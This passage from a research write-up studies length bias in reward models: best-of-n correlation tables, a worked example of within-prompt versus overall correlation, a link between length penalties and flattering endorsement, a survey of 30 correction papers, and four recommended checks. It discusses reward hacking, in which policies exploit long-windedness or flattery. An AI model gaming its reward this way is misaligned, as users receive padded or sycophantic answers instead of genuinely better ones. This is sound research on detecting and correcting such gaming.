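A small model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The table shows the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, for 512 general prompts. It also shows how often the corrected reward model's selection beat the original's, adjusted for length.

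| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

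Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when measured across all prompts together. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and most of the reward models came to favour shorter answers.

The two measures can disagree because some prompts need longer answers, and those answers also score higher. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words, both scoring 0, and another has answers of 300 and 320 words, both scoring 2. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.01 points per word. Subtracting 0.01 points per word almost removes the overall correlation, but it also takes 0.2 points more from the longer answer to each prompt. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would pick the shorter one every time.

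The effects on quality were small and mixed. Calibration made the picks significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. The probe helped four, but its result for the Allen model was the worst in the table. On 807 school mathematics problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of the Allen model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used one fixed strength for calibration, and a weaker setting might have done better. They did not measure other undesired features here, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution.

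### Length and flattery

A length correction might also affect flattery, which users already tend to reward. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models in Cheng and colleagues' data on personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

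This suggests that a length penalty could encourage endorsement, perhaps because it takes more words to explain what someone did wrong. But the link depends on how flattery is measured. When the researchers measured it by the models' separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault, the difference was only 15 characters and not significant. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026) found the opposite link, with a policy that learned to exploit either flattery or long-windedness also doing more of the other. The length-penalty experiment found no significant change in flattery, but it tested whether the model gave up correct answers, not whether it endorsed bad behaviour.

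### Thirty published corrections, and the case for them

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. To count as proof of success, a work had to show that true utility rose on the trained policy's outputs and report changes in a stated list of other undesired features. None did both. Five showed true utility falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests above. Twelve showed a gain in true utility on the policy's outputs but didn't report changes in the other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure true utility on those outputs. None of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence.

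The survey shows that evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that substitution is widespread, and all twelve gains may be real. Even a contaminated success leaves people better off overall, and a developer might sensibly accept it.

*ODIN* (2024) makes a good case for correcting one bias at a time. It trains a reward model to represent an answer's quality separately from its length. It compares methods by the quality they achieve at each length rather than by a single score, which makes it harder for a policy to look better just by writing more. *ODIN* improved the trade-off between quality and length with two different reinforcement learning algorithms, so its evidence comes from trained policies and not just from an audit. It leaves other kinds of reward hacking to future work. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) later found that separating length in this way lowered the reward model's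 overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to prefer the longer answer.

A more precise correction might avoid some of this harm. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025) train an ordinary reward model, fit a small second model to the curve relating its scores to length, and use that curve to correct the reward model. They report that this preserves its ability to predict preferences. According to Lamparth and colleagues, they also found that the curve flattens beyond about 100 tokens. If the same is true of the reward model in the length-penalty experiment, a fixed penalty per token fit its bias poorly, since the answers averaged about 200 tokens. A correction fitted to the curve would have added little penalty for the second hundred tokens and might have done less damage.

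### How to test a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

1. *Test the outputs that optimisation produces.* Use the corrected reward for best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning from a fixed starting policy, and report how true utility and the undesired features change. The judge of true utility should not share the reward's criteria.
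2. *Measure features that the correction did not target.* The minimum is length, confidence and flattery.
3. *Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction.* Removing a term usually changes the spread, which has the same effect as changing β. In the example with three features, the standard deviation on the audit outputs falls from 1.73 to 1.41, so the KL penalty counts for about 22% more. Accuracy at ranking answers doesn't reveal this.
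4. *Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.* The four starting policies in the proof gave four different outcomes with the same correction, and the length-penalty experiment used only one. Developers should also estimate the bias by comparing answers to the same prompt, so that differences between prompts don't distort the correction.
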